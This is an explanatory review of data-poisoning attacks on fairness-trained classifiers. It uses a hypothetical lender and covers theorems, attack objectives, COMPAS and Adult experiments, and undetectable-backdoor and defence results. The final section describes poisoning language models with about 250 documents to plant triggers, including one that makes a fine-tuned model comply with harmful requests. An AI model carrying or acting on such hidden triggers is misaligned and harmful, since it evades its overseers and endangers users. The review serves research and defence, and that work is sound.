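Small groups are more vulnerable because the attacker can concentrate on them. In a file of 10,000 records with 500 older applicants, 100 corrupted records are 1% of the file but equal to 20% of the older group.

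The equal opportunity gap can grow even more. Theorem 2, which covers this gap, replaces the group's share of the population with the share who belong to the group and would also repay. If 40% of the older applicants would repay, those who would repay make up 2% of all applicants, and corrupting 1% of the records could raise the gap by about 25 points.

### Why more data and better methods do not help

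With ten million records instead of ten thousand, the lender would learn the proportions in the corrupted file more precisely. But those proportions are the same for both populations, so the lender still could not tell which one is real.

Changing the method fails for a similar reason. The theorem covers any procedure that takes the corrupted file and returns one of the candidate rules, including reweighing, training under a fairness constraint and setting cut-offs on records from the same file. A method can avoid this limit only by using information from outside the file. In the example, a single trusted record from the East or the West would settle the question, and a random sample of 300 trusted records would have about a 95% chance of containing at least one. Konstantinov and Lampert conclude that provably fair models may require strict data collection.

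Konstantinov and Lampert's Theorem 3 describes a less noticeable case. The model's accuracy stays as high as any candidate rule can achieve, while its demographic parity gap grows by at least $\min\{\alpha/(2P_0),\ 1\}$. At α = 1%, this is 10 points for a group that makes up 5% of the population and 1 point for groups of equal size. They consider this case more of a problem in practice because people often notice an inaccurate model. Bias can go unnoticed for a long time, especially if the system does not collect the protected attribute when it makes decisions. A reviewer who checks only the accuracy of a retrained model would miss it.

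Theorem 4 gives a similar result for equal opportunity, but its bound shrinks to zero when deserving applicants from the two groups are equally common. Konstantinov and Lampert think this weakness comes from their proof technique rather than the problem itself.

These are worst cases. The example has only two candidate rules, chosen to make the attack work, and a real set may be harder to exploit. If the set includes a rule that refuses everyone, the lender can always get a gap of zero by using it, but would then make no loans. The theorems therefore show that no guarantee of fairness can hold for every set of rules, but they do not predict what will happen to a particular lender's model. Chan and Tong's *Adversarial Bias* (2025) comes closer to practice with a theorem about naive Bayes, a standard type of classifier.

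Konstantinov and Lampert also prove that some methods do nearly as well as the lower bounds allow. One such method picks the rule with the lowest weighted sum of error and unfairness on the corrupted data. With enough records, the harm is at most a constant multiple of the lower bound, but the constants are large. At α = 1% and with equal groups, the guarantee allows the gap to grow by about 23 points, compared with a lower bound of 2. For a group that makes up 5% of the population, it allows 150 points, which guarantees nothing because a gap cannot exceed 100. For a lender with a small group, these results therefore don't settle whether the worst case is an increase of about 11 points or much more.

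Than (2026) argues in *No-Free-Fairness* that clean data would not guarantee fairness either. Even if the data are noise-free and a perfect rule exists, learning from a limited sample would still create disparities, because small groups supply few examples. Than proves a weaker result, that for some populations the ratio between two groups' error rates will average at least one quarter. Equal error rates would also satisfy this bound, since their ratio is one. The argument about small samples is still plausible, but unlike the attacker's damage, that problem usually shrinks as the lender collects more records.

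### What randomised decisions can save

Konstantinov and Lampert's learner must use one of the candidate rules unchanged. *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise* (Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2023) allows the learner to follow a rule most of the time and otherwise ignore the application and decide by tossing a weighted coin. The learner can use different probabilities for each group, so it can adjust approval rates gradually instead of switching from one rule to another.

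They first work out how far an attacker can distort the measured approval rate of a fixed rule. For a group that makes up a share $r$ of the population, the limit is

$$\frac{\alpha}{(1-\alpha)\,r+\alpha}$$

With α = 1% and a group share of 5%, this comes to 16.8 points, so a rule that approves both groups equally often could look very unfair in the corrupted data. The learner can make it look fair again by randomizing its decisions for some older applicants. This changes decisions for at most about 17% of older applicants, who make up 5% of the population, or less than 1% of all applicants. Correcting for demographic parity therefore reduces accuracy only slightly.

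The costs differ widely between fairness measures. In the table, "of order α" means at most a fixed multiple of α.

| Constraint | Accuracy the attacker can cost the learner |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Of order α, as with no fairness constraint |
| Equal opportunity | Of order √α, and in the worst case no learner can do better |
| Equalized odds | A constant amount, however small α is |

When α is 1%, √α is 10%, and when α is 0.01%, √α is 1%. The proofs don't specify the constant factors, so these figures are not predictions of the actual loss.

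Requiring equal opportunity reduces accuracy more because the learner cannot tell which records the attacker planted. Suppose a lending rule approves 95% of deserving applicants in both groups, and a few planted records raise the smaller group's measured rate to 100%. The learner would have to identify those records to bring the rate back to 95%. It may be easier to approve every deserving applicant in the larger group too, but that means approving many people who will default.

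Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates across groups. In a small group, the attacker can make almost any pair of true and false positive rates look like the best achievable. The learner must then match those rates in the larger group, even if it has excellent data about that group. Blum and colleagues find the same constant loss for predictive parity, which requires approved applicants to repay equally often in both groups.

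van Rooyen (2026), in *Beyond Blackwell*, shows how fragile equalized odds can be even without an attacker. Imagine a credit report that is wrong for 10% of applicants in each of two equally large groups. Now suppose that the report is always right for one group and wrong for 20% of the other. For a decision-maker who sees only the report, overall accuracy is the same in both cases. But in the second case, approving people with good reports would accept every deserving applicant in one group and only 80% in the other. The only way to satisfy equalized odds is to ignore the report. The example concerns noisy observations and not poisoned training data, but it shows why errors concentrated in one group are so costly under this measure.

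Blum and colleagues measure something different from Konstantinov and Lampert. They calculate how much accuracy a learner loses on the true population when it has to satisfy the fairness constraint on the corrupted data, but they do not bound how unfair the resulting decisions are in that population. In the example with a 5% group, their formula would allow a true demographic parity gap of about 18 points in a model that was perfectly fair on the corrupted data. The small loss of accuracy should therefore not reassure a lender concerned about how it treats older applicants.

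In Theorem 1, the proven loss of accuracy never exceeds α/(1 − α), and only the increase in the gap can be much larger. Blum and colleagues describe the earlier theorems as proving a constant loss of accuracy, which makes the two papers easy to misread when compared.

Their positive results assume that the learner has unlimited data and that at least one of the original candidate rules is fair on the true population. Applying them to loans would also mean deciding some applications by chance, with different odds for each group. A lender would find that hard to explain to a refused applicant, and it would raise the same legal questions as separate cut-offs.

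### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that in some cases no efficient test would let a model's owner discover a backdoor. Their attacker is the company that trains the model, which has much more control than a broker who only supplies data. They imagine a bank that outsources the training of its loan model. The trainer could then secretly sell customers advice on which small details to change, such as the last digits of the loan amount, to be sure of approval.

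One of their results applies to any classifier, as long as the bank can only submit applications and read the decisions. Without the secret key, no efficient procedure can find even one application on which the original and backdoored models disagree. The result depends on the existence of secure digital signatures, as does much of internet security.

A stronger result holds even if the bank inspects all the model's parameters and the training data, but it covers only two simple families of models. One uses random Fourier features, a technique that passes the input through fixed random functions before fitting a simple model. The other consists of neural networks with a single hidden layer. For the first family, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. For the second, it assumes that no efficient program,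 meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, can find a hidden cluster in a large random network of points and links. Researchers widely believe both assumptions, but nobody has proved either.

A fairness audit on ordinary records would miss such a backdoor, as it would the 7,431-dollar trigger. The theorems concern individual inputs, not groups, but a trainer who sold the trigger only to men would create unequal treatment that the audit could not detect.

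*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends these results to models closer to those in use. It proves that backdoors can be undetectable in a wide class of pre-trained image classifiers, assuming that a statistical problem called sparse PCA is hard.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) covers deep networks that meet certain conditions, including a fixed random first layer. The backdoor gives the trainer pairs of different inputs that produce almost the same output. Even with unlimited computing power, an inspector could hardly distinguish a backdoored network from an honestly trained one. The inspector could find such a pair by exhaustive search, but honestly trained networks have such pairs too, so finding one would not show that the network has a backdoor. Bogdanov and colleagues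 also point out a weakness in one of the 2022 work's two strong cases, where someone without the key can efficiently manipulate the model at least as well as the trainer can.

All these attackers control the training or the parameters. An attacker who can only poison data is more limited. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves this for backdoors planted solely through the labels of poisoned examples. If the attacker's examples are enough to teach the model to recognise the trigger, the same number of labelled examples is enough to teach it to a defender who has the model. So an attacker cannot use this method to plant a trigger that works reliably but is impossible for the defender to learn.

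This would help a lender only after it had discovered the backdoor, because the lender would first need examples of applications with and without the trigger. Kaneko does not claim that a defender could detect or remove the backdoor.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) adapts an old method for correcting faulty programs to clean a model without first checking whether it has a backdoor. Goldwasser and other colleagues compare this kind of defence to washing your hands, which removes germs you cannot see.

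Suppose a program for adding numbers gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add $x$ and $y$, the user picks a random number $u$, uses the program to compute $x+u$ and $y-u$, and then uses it again to add the two results. All three answers are right about 61% of the time. Repeating this with new values of $u$ and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely. The user doesn't need to know which inputs the program gets wrong. An attacker who has corrupted the answer for one particular pair gains little, because the user never asks for the sum of that pair directly.

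The same idea works for a model only if the true answers have enough structure to combine in this way. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that a defender can correct individual predictions when the true labels are close to a linear or polynomial function, and can clean an entire model when they are close to one of a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. The defender only needs to query the model and check its accuracy, and does not have to trust whoever trained it. But no defence of this kind can work for every distribution of data, so a bank would need good reason to believe that repayment follows one of these patterns. The guarantee covers only average accuracy and removal of the backdoor, so a cleaned model could still treat groups unequally.

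In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied a different version of the problem, in which the attacker's strategy must work for a randomly chosen trigger. They proved that with unlimited computing power, defending a class of models is exactly as hard as learning it from examples. With realistic limits on computing power, defence is easier than learning, but it is impossible for models complex enough that the way their calculations work can be hidden.

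A defence is also worthwhile only if it costs less than training a new model. A bank that bought a large model might benefit, but the hypothetical lender could train its small model itself. That would protect it from a dishonest trainer, though not from the broker.

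## Experiments in which poisoned data defeated fairness training

In the proofs, small groups are the easiest to attack. The same weakness can turn a bias correction against the people it should treat equally, as a hypothetical example shows. A lender's model approves 400 of 500 creditworthy majority applicants and 16 of 20 creditworthy minority applicants. Both rates are 80%, so the equal opportunity gap is zero. An attacker then adds 20 false records to the lender's data, each describing a minority applicant who looks like a typical defaulter but is labeled "repaid". The model rejects all 20, so it now appears to approve only 16 of 40 creditworthy minority applicants, or 40%.

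The lender is now correcting a gap that does not exist. If it rejects half of the approved majority applicants at random, the majority approval rate falls to 200 of 500, and the records show 40% for both groups. Among real applicants, however, the minority rate is still 80%, so the correction creates a real gap of 40 points and denies loans to 200 creditworthy people.

A better correction could leave decisions about the majority unchanged and approve two-thirds of the minority applicants whom the model rejects. This would raise the recorded minority rate to 32 of 40 and the real rate to about 93%, leaving a gap of 13 points between the groups. But the lender cannot tell which rejected applicants would repay, so it would also approve two-thirds of the minority defaulters it used to turn away. Equal opportunity would allow this because it doesn't cover defaulters. Equalized odds also compares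 approval rates among defaulters, so twenty poisoned records about the minority could force the lender to approve at least two-thirds of the majority's defaulters as well.

### Choosing the records to add

Outside an invented example, an attacker has to work out which records would do the most damage. Researchers usually write this as an optimisation problem with two levels. On the inner level, the developer trains the best model for the available data. On the outer level, the attacker picks data that will make this best model perform badly. Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, stated the problem for a developer who also enforces fairness:

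$$\max_{D_p}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(\hat\theta; X, Y)\right] \quad \text{where} \quad \hat\theta = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{L(\theta;\, D_c \cup D_p)}{|D_c \cup D_p|} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Delta(\theta,\, D_c \cup D_p) \le \delta$$

$D_c$ is the clean data and $D_p$ is the attacker's data. The loss $\ell$ measures how wrong the model is about one record, and $L$ is the sum of the losses over the training data. $\Delta$ is the equalized odds gap on the training data, and $\delta$ is the largest gap the developer allows. In the outer level, the attacker maximises only the error on new cases, so any unfairness that results is a side effect of an attack on accuracy.

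An exact solution is out of reach. Chang and colleagues instead choose records one at a time with the help of a running model, which stands in for the developer's. They give every candidate record $(x,y)$ the score

$$\epsilon\,\ell(\theta; x, y) + \lambda\,\Delta\left(\theta,\ D_c \cup \{(x,y)\}^{\epsilon n}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of clean records and $\epsilon$ is the poisoning rate, so the attacker may add $\epsilon n$ records. The first term is high when the running model gets the candidate badly wrong. The second measures how unfair the model would look if all $\epsilon n$ added records were copies of the candidate, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term. The highest-scoring record joins the poisoned set, the running model takes a small training step, and the search repeats. In the version that usually did the most damage, $\lambda$ was 100 times $\epsilon$ and the running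 model had no fairness constraint. With $\lambda$ at zero, the method reduces to an older attack on the accuracy of ordinary models.

Chang and colleagues tested two kinds of attack. In adversarial sampling, the attacker can only select genuine records from a pool. In adversarial labelling, the attacker can also flip the labels of the selected records. In both attacks, the attacker has the clean training data and knows the type of model, its settings and its fairness constraint.

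### The first test on models trained to be fair

The main experiment used COMPAS, a dataset of criminal records from Broward County, Florida, released by ProPublica journalists. The task is to predict whether a defendant will be rearrested within two years. Chang and colleagues kept the 5,278 black and white defendants and compared the two groups. They also used the Census Income dataset, often called Adult, with sex as the protected attribute.

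The researchers trained four versions of logistic regression, a simple model that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, on each dataset. The first had no fairness constraint. The second and third used the in-processing method of Agarwal and colleagues, with allowed gaps of 10 points and 1 point. The fourth used the post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues, which reduces the equalized odds gap on the training data to exactly zero. The attacker's records equalled 10% of the clean training data, or about 9% of the combined file. The table gives the average equalized odds gap on clean COMPAS test records over 100 runs, in percentage points.

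| Added records | No fairness constraint | 10-point limit | 1-point limit | Exactly fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 11 | 6 | 7 |
| Random genuine records | 19 | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| Genuine records chosen by the older attack | 26 | 19 | 30 | 27 |
| Genuine records chosen by the new attack | not reported | 29 | 37 | 53 |
| New attack, with label flips allowed | not reported | 28 | 39 | 55 |

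Under adversarial sampling, the exactly fair model's gap rose from 7 to 53 points, while the unconstrained model's rose from 21 to 26. Each model was trained on a different poisoned set, designed to target it. When both were trained on the set designed for the unconstrained model, the exactly fair model's gap reached 27 points, compared with the unconstrained model's 26. In this stricter comparison, fairness training lost its entire benefit but did not leave the model much worse off than an ordinary one.

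The new sampling attack also cut the exactly fair model's accuracy from 87.4% to 71.6%, while the older attack cut the unconstrained model's from 93.7% to 87.6%. Stricter fairness limits generally led to worse results under the new attack. The developer would not see this unfairness in the training data, where the exactly fair model still had a gap of zero.

### Why the poison gathers in the smallest subgroup

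Equalized odds compares error rates within four subgroups, one for each combination of group and label. On COMPAS, most of the records that the strongest attack selected came from the smallest subgroup, which made up 7.2% of the clean training data (about 152 of 2,111 records). Adding one record can change that subgroup's error rate by roughly two-thirds of a percentage point, but the largest subgroup's by only about a seventh of a point. The attacker could add 211 records, which would make up 58% of the smallest subgroup if all of them went into it.

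An ordinary model can misclassify such records with relatively little effect on its total error, and its accuracy on them was in fact close to zero. A model with a fairness constraint has to fit them better because they largely determine one of the rates it must equalise. The version with the 1-point limit classified about 20% of the poisoned records correctly, and about 40% when Chang and colleagues doubled the number of poisoned records, but its accuracy on the clean records fell.

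Most of that damage fell on the larger racial group, as in the invented example. Without a fairness constraint, the smaller group lost more accuracy. A wide gap after this attack therefore does not mean that the model disadvantages the minority. That result might satisfy someone who wanted to discredit a lender, but an attacker trying to keep women from getting loans could find that the attack mostly hurt men.

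The effects on the Adult dataset, averaged over 50 runs, were smaller. Adversarial sampling raised the exactly fair model's gap from 3 to at most 19 points and left the unconstrained model's gap at about 6. One reason is that the attacker's pool contained only enough high-income women, the smallest subgroup, to reach a poisoning rate of 7.7%.

A much cruder attack, flipping the labels of randomly chosen records, did better on Adult. It raised the gap to 24 points for both the exactly fair model and the one with the 1-point limit. It requires no optimisation and no knowledge of the model, so a careless or dishonest labeller could do it. Optimised label flipping raised the exactly fair model's gap further, to 34 points. On COMPAS, random flipping had almost no effect on fairness.

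### The hard cases went to the attacker

The COMPAS figures depend on an unusual step in preparing the data. Logistic regression on the original records is right only 66.6% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common outcome. Chang and colleagues thought that such low accuracy would hide the effect of the poison, so they trained another model on the whole dataset and kept only the 60% of records that it fitted best. After this filtering, logistic regression was right 94% of the time.

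The researchers then put those difficult cases in the attacker's pool, where they made up 2,112 of 2,639 records. The attacker in the sampling experiment used only genuine records with true labels, but most of the records available were of a kind that the clean data no longer contained. A real broker would not have this advantage, because the lender's own files would also include many difficult cases.

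Careful selection still mattered, since adding hard cases at random widened the exactly fair model's gap to only 15 points, compared with 53 for the chosen ones. On Adult, the researchers removed only 10% of the records and the effects were smaller, although the datasets also differ in other ways. The experiment shows that selection alone can defeat a fairness constraint under these conditions, but it gives little basis for predicting a 53-point gap at a lender that trains on all its records.

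### A second test found smaller gaps

A year later, Van, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning*, attacked the same two kinds of correction on the same two datasets. They used support vector machines, which separate two classes with a boundary as far as possible from the nearest records. A weight $\alpha$ sets how the attacker divides effort between causing errors and widening the fairness gap, with all of it on errors at $\alpha = 1$ and all of it on the gap at $\alpha = 0$. Besides selecting records and flipping labels, the attacker can also change one yes-or-no feature of a record.

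At a poisoning rate of 10% on COMPAS, the exactly fair model's equalized odds gap rose from 9.5 points to between 19.0 and 19.8 when the attacker concentrated on fairness. The largest gap for any model and attack was 21.5 points. These increases roughly doubled the original gap but were far below the 53 points in the earlier paper.

Van and colleagues also ran the earlier sampling attack and got 15.6 points for the exactly fair model. They appear to have used the weaker of its two versions, which had reached 25 points in Chang and colleagues' test. They also used a different type of model and averaged only five runs. The two papers therefore do not contradict each other, but Van and colleagues' result does not independently support the highest figure.

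In the rerun, with an allowed gap of 12 points, the earlier sampling attack made the in-processing model less accurate but fairer by this measure, lowering its test gap from 10.8 to 5.1 points. An attack on accuracy can make a model treat both groups equally badly, so an attacker who wants to make a model less fair needs to target fairness directly.

Van and colleagues also tested demographic parity. The exactly fair model's gap was 4.6 points before the attacks and no more than 5.7 after any of them, though its accuracy fell by several points. The in-processing models were less stable, and the gap of the one with the loosest limit rose from 17.5 to as much as 24.6 points. Tightening the limit generally reduced the gap under attack, whereas both papers found the opposite for equalized odds under sampling attacks. The choice of fairness measure can therefore affect how well the correction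 withstands poisoning, although one dataset and five runs are too few to establish a general rule.

Fairness training also exists for clustering, in which a program sorts people into groups without using labels. *Reproducibility Study of "Robust Fair Clustering"* (2024) repeated an earlier attack on leading fair clustering methods, added datasets and confirmed that the methods were vulnerable. The attack changes the protected attribute recorded for a small share of people. Its success supports the broader claim that a fairness method can depend dangerously on a few entries, though results for clustering may not carry over to decisions such as loan approvals.

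### Attacks on ordinary models

Several better-known experiments attacked models with no bias mitigation. The first, *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (Solans, Biggio and Castillo, 2020), was published two months before Chang and colleagues' paper. It also uses a two-level problem, but the goal of its outer level is unfairness. The attacker takes a set of clean records and pretends that everyone in the disadvantaged group deserves approval and everyone in the advantaged group deserves rejection. The attacker then looks for poison that makes the trained model as wrong as possible about these pretend labels. Such a model rejects more of the disadvantaged group and approves more of the advantaged one.

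To create a poisoned record, the attacker starts with a real record and flips its label. The attacker then calculates how small changes to the record's features would affect the trained model, moves the features in the most harmful direction, and repeats the process. The features must stay within the range seen in real data. The attacker flips the label first because a record that the model already classifies correctly may not show which direction to move the features.

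Solans and colleagues tested a poisoning attack on fairness using synthetic data and 6,167 COMPAS records. It increased the disparities between groups and had a smaller effect on accuracy. For comparison, they ran a standard attack on accuracy, which changed fairness much less. They also tested an attacker who had never seen the training data or the model, made no queries to the model, and designed the poison against a substitute trained on similar data. The poison still worked, but at poisoning rates above about 20% its effects became erratic and accuracy sometimes dropped enough to reveal the attack. Poison designed for logistic regression also worked well against support vector machines and naive Bayes, and less well against decision trees and random forests.

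Mehrabi and colleagues followed in December 2020 with two attacks that later papers often use as baselines. In the anchoring attack, the attacker picks an advantaged person with an unfavourable label and adds false records of near-identical advantaged people with favourable labels. The attacker also picks a disadvantaged person with a favourable label and adds near-identical disadvantaged people with unfavourable labels. The model then learns to approve people like the first and reject people like the second. The attacker can choose these targets at random, or choose those who resemble the most other people in the data so that the false records affect as many people as possible.

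Their influence attack moves the false records step by step, as Solans and colleagues' method does, but with a different objective:

$$\text{attacker's objective} = \text{error} + \lambda\,\operatorname{Cov}(A, d)$$

The first term is the model's ordinary error. In the second, $A$ is a person's protected attribute and $d$ is the person's distance from the model's decision boundary, positive on the approval side and negative on the other. Their covariance, a measure of how the two vary together, grows as one group moves towards approval and the other towards rejection. The attacker tries to increase this covariance, which other researchers had introduced so that developers could keep it small when training fair models.

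Mehrabi and colleagues tested the attacks on COMPAS, German credit records, and a survey used to predict whether a person had ever used cocaine. Sex was the protected attribute in each. The influence attack was the most effective at making the models unfair. The anchoring attack was faster and usually reduced accuracy less, so it would be harder to notice.

Three groups tried to replicate this work, with different outcomes. Nalmpantis, Panagiotopoulos and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, confirmed most of the original claims and supplied corrections for the rest. Both attacks affected fairness in their tests. They also reversed the sign of $\lambda$ and used the influence attack to reduce bias in a dataset. Tafuro, Lombardo and colleagues (2022), in a report with the same title, could not reproduce the results from the paper alone and had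 trouble even with its code. After rewriting parts of the code and making many assumptions, they found support for three of the five main claims. Kirca, Hamerslag and colleagues (2022) published their attempt as *[¬Re] Reproducibility Study of 'Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks'*. The journal ReScience C uses "[¬Re]" to mark a failed replication. The basic finding that these attacks can make an ordinary model less fair has reasonable support, but the exact figures are less reliable.

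Mehrabi and colleagues formulated their two attacks against a developer who minimises the training loss, with no constraint on fairness. Their experiment therefore shows that poison can bias an ordinary model, not that it can defeat bias mitigation. Van and colleagues nevertheless wrote that the attacks targeted models trained with a fairness constraint, and *Everyone's a little bit racist* (October 2026), a paper on a different kind of attack, repeated the error.

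### The 2025 attack on four types of model

Chan and Tong's *Adversarial Bias* (November 2025) is the most recent detailed experiment on centrally held data. It also targets ordinary models. The basic idea is to give false records favourable labels if they belong to the advantaged group and unfavourable labels if they belong to the disadvantaged group. With enough such records, a model could learn to decide by group alone.

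For naive Bayes, the researchers proved that this will happen. A naive Bayes classifier estimates how common each feature is among people with each label, multiplies the estimates as if the features were unrelated, and picks the label with the higher product. Write $A=1$ for the advantaged group, $A=0$ for the disadvantaged one, and $Y=1$ for the favourable label. For someone in group $a$, the classifier chooses the label that matches the group whenever this ratio exceeds 1:

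$$\frac{P(Y=a)}{P(Y=1-a)} \times \frac{P(A=a \mid Y=a)}{P(A=a \mid Y=1-a)} \times \prod_i \frac{P(X_i=x_i \mid Y=a)}{P(X_i=x_i \mid Y=1-a)}$$

The attacker adds records to both groups so that the two labels are equally common, and gives the other features random values so that they become nearly useless for predicting the label. Nearly everyone with the favourable label is now advantaged and nearly everyone with the unfavourable label is not, so the odds that an advantaged person has the favourable label grow without limit as records are added. Eventually the classifier approves the whole advantaged group and rejects everyone else, and the demographic parity and equalized odds gaps both reach 100 percentage points.

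The proof allows the attacker an unlimited number of records and guarantees that some number is enough, without specifying how many. Chan and Tong therefore use real people's features for a practical attack. They train a substitute model, find people whose predicted outcome does not match their group, copy them with the label that does, and retrain. They repeat this until the budget runs out, build 100 candidate sets in this way, and keep the one with the best balance of unfairness and accuracy.

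The attack was also tested on the German credit, drug and COMPAS data, again with sex as the protected attribute. The table shows the range of results across the three datasets when the attacker added as many records as the clean data contained.

| Type of model | Rise in equalized odds gap (points) | Fall in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 45 to 83 | 41 to 42 |
| Logistic regression | 77 to 83 | 24 to 28 |
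| Decision tree | 73 to 78 | 21 to 31 |
| Nearest neighbours | 16 to 75 | 4 to 25 |

A nearest-neighbours model copies the outcomes of the most similar people in the training data. It resisted the attack best on COMPAS, where its gap rose by only 16 points. The new attack improves on earlier work most clearly for decision trees, on which the anchoring attacks had little effect or even reduced the gaps on some datasets. The improvement is less clear for logistic regression. On COMPAS, one version of the anchoring attack widened the gap by 67 points and lowered accuracy by 13 points, while the new attack widened the gap by 77 points and lowered accuracy by 28. Chan and Tong did not include the influence attack in their comparison, although Mehrabi and colleagues had found it to be the strongest.

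The figures in the table do not fit the paper's abstract, which describes the poison as a small fraction of the data that leaves general performance intact. Half of the combined file was false, and accuracy fell by more than 20 points, so a lender would probably not put the model into use. The gaps were smaller at lower poisoning rates.

Chan and Tong tested their attack on ordinary models because many deployed systems have no bias mitigation, and they left tests on fairness-trained models to future work. Those tests could have very different results, as a small example of reweighing shows. Suppose a dataset contains 100 men and 100 women, and half of each group repaid. The attacker adds 100 men who repaid and 100 women who defaulted. Now 150 of 200 men repaid, but only 50 of 200 women did. Reweighing gives the 150 men who repaid and the 150 women who defaulted a weight of 0.67 each, and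 everyone else a weight of 2. In the weighted data, half of each group again repaid, so the false link between sex and repayment is gone.

This attack creates the kind of pattern that a bias correction removes, although the false records would keep some influence and could still do harm through their other features. The attack on COMPAS by Chang and colleagues instead gave the correction a false measurement to act on. Results from ordinary models therefore cannot show how a corrected model would respond, and estimates of the harm based on them could be too high or too low.

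### The meaning of "EOD"

The papers' "EOD" results are hard to compare because the abbreviation stands for different measures. Mehrabi and colleagues use it for the equal opportunity gap, while Chan and Tong use it for the equalized odds gap, which is always at least as large. A higher EOD in Chan and Tong's paper could therefore reflect the different definition rather than a stronger attack. Chan and Tong avoid this problem in their tests by measuring the anchoring attacks and their own in the same way.

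Solans and colleagues use another measure, the average odds difference, which is the mean of the differences between groups in true and false positive rates, so differences in opposite directions cancel out. If a lender approves deserving men 20 points more often than deserving women, and undeserving women 20 points more often than undeserving men, the average odds difference is zero while the equalized odds gap is 20 points.

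### Tests from 2026

Searches of papers from 2026 found no new experiment in which an attacker poisons the training data of a single developer's fairness-trained classifier. Such a study may exist, and defence researchers have run related tests with an attack called F-Attack and a defence called FR-Train. Recent research on attacking fairness has shifted to other settings.

In federated learning, several organisations train a shared model by exchanging parameter updates while keeping their data to themselves. A dishonest participant can send harmful updates without inventing any records. According to *Fairis* (2026), the attack in *Fairness-Constrained Optimization Attack in Federated Learning* (2025) increased disparity by as much as 90%, and FairFed, a method for training fair federated models, did not contain it. This attack targets bias mitigation, so it is closer to the work of Chang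 and Van than to that of Mehrabi. The size of the effect is hard to judge without the starting disparity. If the 90% is relative, a gap of 5 points could grow to 9.5. The attacker also has more power than a broker, who can submit files but has no direct access to the model's parameters.

In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), the attacker is the model's owner, who wants to pass a fairness audit with an unfair model. The owner knows part of the audit data in advance and, during training, labels records so that the model meets demographic parity on the audit data but violates it elsewhere. Extra copies of the audit records help the deception get past a statistical test. On several standard datasets, the models appeared fair to the auditor but were unfair on other data. This is data poisoning aimed at an auditor. If the lender buys its model, the seller could do the same.

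### Small files, informed attackers and high poisoning rates

Most of the evidence that poisoned records can defeat a classifier's fairness training comes from Chang and colleagues and from Van and colleagues. The two papers use the same datasets and types of correction, and both remove hard cases, so they are less independent than two studies would normally be. The datasets are also small. The COMPAS test set had 528 people, of whom about 38 would belong to the smallest subgroup, so one changed decision there moves a rate by more than 2.5 percentage points. Averaging 100 runs evens out much of that noise, but every run reshuffles the same 5,278 defendants. The German credit data is smaller still and leaves about 200 people for testing. A large lender would get steadier measurements from its own files, though the worst-case bounds give no reason to think that size alone would protect it.

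The attackers in both papers also knew a great deal, including the clean training data and the fairness constraint, whereas a broker knows only the files it handled. Solans and colleagues showed that an attacker can poison ordinary models without access to the training data. For models trained with fairness constraints, the best evidence that an uninformed attacker could succeed is the random label flipping on Adult. Computing power would not be an obstacle, since Van and colleagues' methods chose a full set of COMPAS poison in 9 to 17 seconds, while three older attacks took between 19 minutes and an hour and a half.

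Most results for fairness-trained models assume a poisoning rate of 10%. For a lender with 8,000 training records, that is 800 poisoned records, which only a major supplier could provide. Van and colleagues tested other rates with a version of their attack that aimed mostly at accuracy. At 2.5%, the fairness gap of an in-processing model stayed at about 9 points, although its accuracy fell by 6 to 8 points. At 15%, the gap was between 11 and 14 points. They did not report the same test for the version that aimed only at fairness.

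The size of the smallest subgroup may matter more than the size of the whole file. The COMPAS attacker had about 1.4 poisoned records for every genuine one in the smallest subgroup. If older applicants who would repay made up 2% of the lender's 8,000 records, an attacker could reach the same ratio with about 220 records, or 2.8% of the file. But this ratio alone does not determine the outcome. On Adult, the attacker's pool held nearly three candidates for every genuine record in the smallest subgroup, yet the same sampling attack widened the exactly fair model's gap by only 16 points, compared with 46 on COMPAS.

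## Experiments with poisoned text and hidden triggers in large models

No outsider can write a tenth of the text used to train a large language model, although a broker might supply a tenth of a lender's loan records. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in an enormous collection of text, mostly from the web. A model with 13 billion parameters might be trained on 260 billion tokens. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to supply a fixed share of them, such as 0.1%. At about 1,700 tokens per poisoned document, that would be more than 150,000 documents, and larger models would require more.

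### 250 documents at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Every size was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using a computing budget efficiently, so the largest models trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on twice that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. A model that has learned the backdoor writes normally until the trigger appears in its input, and then produces nonsense.

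The attack failed with 100 documents and worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 after the trigger already meant visibly damaged text, and by the end of training the rise exceeded 200 in every model trained with 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

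Two further experiments gave similar results. In one, a model with 6.9 billion parameters learned to switch from English to German after a trigger, and the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, not on their share of the data. In the other, Souly and colleagues used fine-tuning, a shorter stage of training that adapts a pretrained model, for instance to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They trained a model to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

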